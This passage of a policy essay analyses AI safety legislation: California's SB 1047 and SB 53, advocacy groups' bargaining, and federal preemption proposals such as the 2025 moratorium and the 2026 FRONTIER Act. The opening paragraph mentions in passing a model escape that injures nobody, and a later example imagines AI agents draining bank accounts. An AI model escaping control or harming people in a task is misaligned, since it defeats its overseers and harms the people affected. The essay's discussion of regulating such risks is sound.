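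If California's first summary contains no incidents, developers may have had none, they may have failed to report them, or the events may have fallen outside the law's narrow definition of an incident. A model's escape that injured nobody, for example, could fall outside that definition. Supporters could learn more by comparing the summary with incidents that companies have disclosed to the European Commission or the press.

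### Low priority or lack of choice

Several of SB 1047's most important supporters backed SB 53, even though it dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown duty, the audits and the oversight board. Their support shows that they preferred SB 53 to no bill, which was the likely alternative after the veto. It is weaker evidence that they considered the dropped provisions negotiable, because they might have refused the cuts if a stronger law could have passed.

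A group's requests when Newsom has no say can help show whether it gave up a provision because it was a low priority or because it had no choice. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 53 without audits or a shutdown duty. In September 2026, it signed the letter asking the US Senate's leaders for mandatory audits, and it has also backed the federal AI Kill Switch Act. It evidently still cared about both provisions but was willing to do without them in one law and campaign for them in the next. By contrast, the Secure AI Project's coalition letter for SB 53 promoted CalCompute but did not mention the lost price rules, which suggests that they were a lower priority for the coalition as a whole.

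The Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media supported SB 53, which lets companies set their own safety standards, and later signed the Senate letter demanding that the government set them. They could accept a law that fell short of their demand because California remained free to pass a stricter one. Their support does not show that they would accept a law that permanently left the standards to companies.

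Audits stayed in SB 53 until shortly before the final votes, even with a start date as late as 2030, and were dropped in a round of amendments intended to reduce opposition. The expert group had emphasised independent evaluation only three months earlier. This timing suggests that audits were dropped under pressure. If sponsors had offered to drop them before anyone objected, they probably cared little about them. Dated drafts and letters between Wiener's office, the sponsors, the companies and the governor's staff could show who proposed each change and what they received for it.

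Comparisons between states can also help. Illinois required yearly audits, so requiring them was not politically impossible. But Illinois acted later, after two other states had passed laws and models had become more capable. A better comparison would be between two states that considered similar bills at the same time, where only one governor had threatened a veto.

Researchers could also question the groups directly, using the method that Cavatorta and colleagues applied to peace agreements. They could give each organisation several versions of SB 53, with and without audits, a release ban, a shutdown requirement and whistleblower protection, and ask it to rank them alongside having no law. If a group ranked every version without a release ban below no law, the ban would be core. If it ranked some versions without a ban above no law but still preferred those with one, the ban would be valuable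 but negotiable. The answers should be private, to discourage bluffing.

The two bills are a poor test of whether civil-rights groups would bargain, because neither contained a provision on discrimination that they could trade away. In 2024, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that reshaped SB 1047, had a separate bill on discrimination, AB 2930. It would have required impact assessments of automated tools used for important decisions, and notice to the people affected. It would be a better test if a legislator combined those duties with SB 53's and then, shortly before the vote, offered to drop the impact assessments to save the rest.

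## Trading state laws for a federal standard

Many supporters of SB 53 could accept a weak law because California remained free to pass a stricter one. Congress could take that freedom away through preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress may also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Technology companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, so preemption is probably the most valuable thing supporters of regulation can offer them in return for a federal law. But a group that offers it may give up state laws that matter mainly to its allies.

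### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Suppose Congress passes a law that gives them 15 days. If the federal law is a floor, states may set stricter rules, and New York can keep its shorter deadline. If it is a ceiling, the deadline is 15 days everywhere. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their rules and puts no federal rule in their place, so developers would have no deadline.

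Companies have little reason to support a floor, because they would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state laws. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The unions and the signatories of the September letter to the Senate asked for a floor, meaning they wanted a federal law without giving up state laws in return. Public pressure might win them one, but in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

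Which state laws a preemption clause covers matters as much as the clause's form. If Congress required safety tests for frontier models and barred all state AI laws, catastrophic-risk groups would get their tests, but civil-rights groups would lose state rules on hiring software and parents' groups would lose state rules on chatbots, with no federal rule in exchange. If the clause barred only state rules on frontier models, the catastrophic-risk groups would be the ones giving up state laws, and they would get the federal tests in return.

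### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to use. Automated decision systems included the simple formulas some employers use to rank applicants. The moratorium came with no federal safety standard.

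The Senate's version made federal broadband funding conditional on states stopping enforcement of their AI laws, as the Federation of American Scientists (2025) explained when it urged Congress to reject it. Public Citizen objected that states would face "an impossible choice between protecting their residents and providing broadband access".

The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes that objection and also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Other opponents included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Common Sense Media, the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference and the Institute for Family Studies, along with 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

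These opponents would have struggled to write an AI law together, but each could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons, to protect the state laws it valued. The moratorium also offered none of them a federal rule, so a group that switched sides would have gained nothing.

In the last days of June, two Republican senators offered some opponents of the moratorium a compromise. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, agreed on new text with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The text cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children, artists and others. Public Citizen (2025) replied that the new language "fixes nothing" and called the exemptions "meaningless", because a catch-all clause denied them to any state law that placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. For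 example, a company could argue in court that requiring chatbots to check users' ages was an undue burden.

Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and for privacy online. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, and other senators who had been willing to accept a moratorium must have done the same. Blackburn later proposed her own national AI framework. The result is good evidence that a moratorium without federal rules could not get through the Senate that summer, but weak evidence that senators would reject preemption in exchange for a federal standard.

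### The executive order and the campaign money

Republican leaders in the House tried again in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act for criticism.

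The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules but exempt some subjects, including child safety and the states' own use of AI. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress similar recommendations. The child safety exemption suggests that the administration had learned from the failed moratorium, when parents' groups were among the hardest opponents to answer.

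The order weakened the groups' bargaining position even before any court ruled on a state law. A group that refuses a federal deal keeps the existing state laws, so a deal is worth accepting only if it is better than those laws. If the Justice Department might get the state laws overturned, a weaker federal offer can look acceptable.

Both sides also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured a single national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI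 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published their draft bill the same week.

### What the 2026 texts would displace

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a 4 June draft published by Lori Trahan's office, would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026). It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports.

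The table compares how the moratorium and the two later texts would affect different kinds of state law. Some of the 2026 entries are interpretations that a court might reject.

| Kind of state law | House moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General discrimination law, applied to AI | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Duties on employers that use hiring software | Displaced | Kept | Kept |
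| Bias tests a developer must run before release | Displaced | Probably displaced | Probably kept |
| Public summaries of training data | Displaced | Displaced | Probably kept |
| Rules on how companies offer chatbots to children | Displaced | Kept | Kept |
| Rules on how developers train chatbots, to protect children | Displaced | Probably displaced | Kept |
| Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |

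The June draft's weakness was that it preempted state rules for far more developers than it regulated. Its main safety duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause covered every developer of every model. The draft also counted anyone who fine-tuned an existing model as a developer, so a small vendor that adapted a model for hiring would have escaped state rules on how it trained and tested the model without taking on any of the federal safety duties.

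The draft preserved state laws on deployment and use, but many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it regulates how a company offers the chatbot to the public. But if complying means changing how the company trains or tests the model before release, a court might treat it as a law on development.

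The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this uncertainty by reversing the default. The 2025 moratorium would have banned state AI laws with some exceptions, so a state could not have responded to a harm the drafters had not anticipated. The FRONTIER Act lists the subjects closed to states and leaves the rest open. If AI agents start emptying people's bank accounts in some new way, a state can pass a consumer-protection law against it without finding an exemption.

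Parts of the list are still broad. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which is not limited to frontier models or to catastrophes. Because the bill exempts laws protecting minors, a state could require developers to report chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves, but a similar duty for incidents involving adults might be preempted. The word "new" is also unclear, since a state could argue that obligations it had already enacted were not new. The sponsors evidently meant to include those obligations, because their summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the clause is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

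On a literal reading, California could not enforce SB 53's disclosure duties for frontier models but, oddly, might be able to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done. Such a ban might survive because it requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, though a court could still strike it down if it found a conflict with the federal scheme.

In the June draft, the preemption clause expired after three years, as did the federal duties on transparency and audits. The clause in the FRONTIER Act covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date. A narrow permanent clause is better for a civil-rights group than a broad temporary one, but the choice is harder for a catastrophic-risk group. The narrow clause covers exactly the state laws that group fought for, and a future Congress might weaken the federal duties while leaving the ban on state laws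 in place.

### What the federal side would give

The FRONTIER Act goes well beyond SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, which SB 53 leaves to the companies. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and the largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also create an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order.

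State attorneys general could opt in and sue companies under the federal law, but a state's case would stop if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violation. The state's case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a company could therefore block state suits by bringing a weak case itself.

Another concession, outside the preemption clause, would make licensed auditors that failed to notice a catastrophic danger immune from lawsuits under federal and state law, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Injured people would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The June draft had a similar rule. The immunity may encourage firms to become auditors, but it takes away a remedy that consumer groups value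 and gives auditors less reason to be careful.

Timing also matters because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and displaced state laws at once, the requirements would not be due until 30 June, and agencies often miss such deadlines. States could not fill the gap. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. One sentence in the bill could do this, and companies would lose only a few months of uniformity.

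### Who would accept preemption, and on what terms

The June draft drew objections from almost every part of the movement. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". ARI also published a letter from state legislators, who wrote that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" (ARI (2026)). Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants answered with a "hard no" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large tech companies, said the bill would trade away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

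Some of the objectors named terms they might accept. Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on risks from advanced systems. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Some 130 organisations set a stricter condition in the letter published by Check My Ads, writing that Congress should offer "far stronger protections than the state laws on each area it would erase".

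Steinhauser's wording lets a bill make up for lost protection against one harm with stronger protection against another, but the words "each area" in the letter rule this out. Suppose a bill imposes strict rules on frontier models and displaces a modest state law on hiring software. Someone who applied Steinhauser's test to the bill as a whole could decide that it protected more than it preempted. Under the letter's test the bill fails, because it puts nothing in place of the hiring law. Steinhauser may well agree with the letter on this, since he complained that the states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

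The letter also anticipated an attempt to win support with other provisions. Its opening, given in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), says that federal standards-setting, workforce training and transparency from the largest developers are "worth doing", but that Congress can do these things on their own merits at any time. The signatories included the Service Employees International Union, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

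The narrower July bill changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far. It now thought better of the bill, as Lori Trahan's office reported in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. AVERI's policy director, Nat Purser, gave the narrower preemption as one of her reasons for confidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

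These people had all seen the preemption clause, so they were at least willing to consider giving up state frontier laws. But Trahan's office published no statements from a union or major civil-rights coalition. Some of those groups may have stopped objecting once the bill left alone the laws they cared about, though that shouldn't be counted as support.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, the signatories of the September letter asked instead for a federal floor that states could exceed.

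### Detaching allies one at a time

An exemption protects one group's state laws and gives that group less reason to fight for everyone else's. Suppose a preemption bill has 50 votes in the Senate and needs 60. Child-safety, civil-rights and catastrophic-risk groups each have the trust of a different five undecided senators, so the sponsor needs only two of the three groups. The sponsor can win over the child-safety groups by exempting laws on children and the catastrophic-risk groups by offering a federal rule on frontier models, and still displace every state law on discrimination.

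The catastrophic-risk group may regret losing those laws and still accept the deal. If it values the federal rule at 4 points and its ally's state laws at 2, it gains 2 points by settling. The civil-rights group, which values the same laws at 10, loses all 10. A group that expects the other two to settle will want to settle first, for fear of having nothing left to offer if it negotiates last. That fear makes the sponsor's work easier.

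This strategy works only if the sponsor can write an exemption that the group trusts. Blackburn and Cruz failed at this in 2025 because their catch-all clause made the exemptions depend on how a judge would weigh the burden on AI companies. The groups' interests must also be separable. A state law on chatbots may protect children, adults with depression and customers' privacy, so exempting only the part about children leaves its other supporters with a reason to fight. Every exemption also reduces what companies gain from the bill. If a sponsor exempted state laws protecting children, workers, artists, consumers and civil rights, Congress would have little left to preempt except frontier safety laws.

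That is roughly what happened between June and July 2026. The FRONTIER Act protects child-safety and consumer laws and leaves catastrophic-risk groups to negotiate over their own. Those groups would give up state laws they care about and get stronger federal rules on the same subject. Although this can look like a successful attempt to detach them from their allies, no ally would have to give up anything in exchange for those rules, which is the main difference from the imaginary Senate bill.

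The groups can defend themselves by agreeing not to make separate deals. To do this, they need a demand that all of them can support. "A floor, not a ceiling" works because it protects everyone's state laws without ranking them. They also have to share the offers they receive, or a sponsor can tell each group that the others are about to settle. Most importantly, each group must be willing to lose a bill it wants. In the example, the catastrophic-risk group would have to turn down a gain of 2 points, which it might do if it expected to need the civil-rights group's help with another bill next year.

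Nothing suggests that the signatories of the September letter made such a promise. A public letter makes defecting harder, since a group that later accepted a ceiling would have to explain itself, but the letter doesn't bind anyone. Joint refusal also gives every member a veto, including members who would never accept any federal deal. Delay matters most to people who expect a catastrophe within a few years. A catastrophic-risk group offered the Senate's power to block unsafe models might reasonably ask how long it should wait for the sake of other groups' laws.

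A weaker promise would be easier to keep. Each group could agree not to support a bill that overrode an ally's state laws unless the ally accepted the replacement, but remain free to trade away its own state laws. Catastrophic-risk groups could then endorse a version of the FRONTIER Act that clearly left room for chatbot laws, but they would have to refuse a Senate bill that overrode state laws on hiring, even if it included strong powers to block dangerous models.

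### Whether preemption is negotiable

Better evidence would settle only part of the dispute. Researchers could measure what companies spend to comply with different state laws, and a few years of federal enforcement would show whether Washington could be trusted with the job. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the draft's rules would be "just words on paper". A well-staffed agency would answer his objection, but it would do less to persuade critics such as Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called preemption a "non-starter", if they believe that states should govern themselves. That core belief doesn't depend on how well a federal agency works.

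Negotiators can easily divide preemption by limiting the subjects it covers, setting an expiry date or delaying it until federal rules are ready. In a little over a year, the proposed duration fell from ten years to five and then to three, and the scope narrowed from all AI laws to laws on development and then to three areas of catastrophic-risk policy. Narrowing the scope won more support than shortening the duration. Public Citizen did not change its position when Blackburn and Cruz halved the moratorium's length, but Public Knowledge accepted a clause with no expiry date once it covered only what the federal law regulated.

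Offers of gains in other policy areas have been less persuasive. The June draft included grants for AI-literacy courses and required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI played a substantial part. A teachers' union had good reason to want both, but Weingarten still rejected the bill. The broadband money in 2025 was offered to states, not advocacy groups, but it hardened Public Citizen's opposition. Federal rules on the same harm as the state laws are a more promising offer, but nobody has yet made that offer to civil-rights groups in a major preemption bill. Their refusals so far don't show how they would respond to a federal law on discriminatory software that was stronger than the state laws it replaced.

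Judging by their past conduct, catastrophic-risk groups seem to have the most room to bargain. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Encode and the Secure AI Project remained sponsors after Wiener added that clause, which suggests that they can accept preemption when the overriding law covers the same danger. They gave up little, because hardly any city was likely to regulate frontier models. Giving up the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be a much larger concession, and the sponsors' willingness to make it remains untested until Congress brings a bill to a vote.
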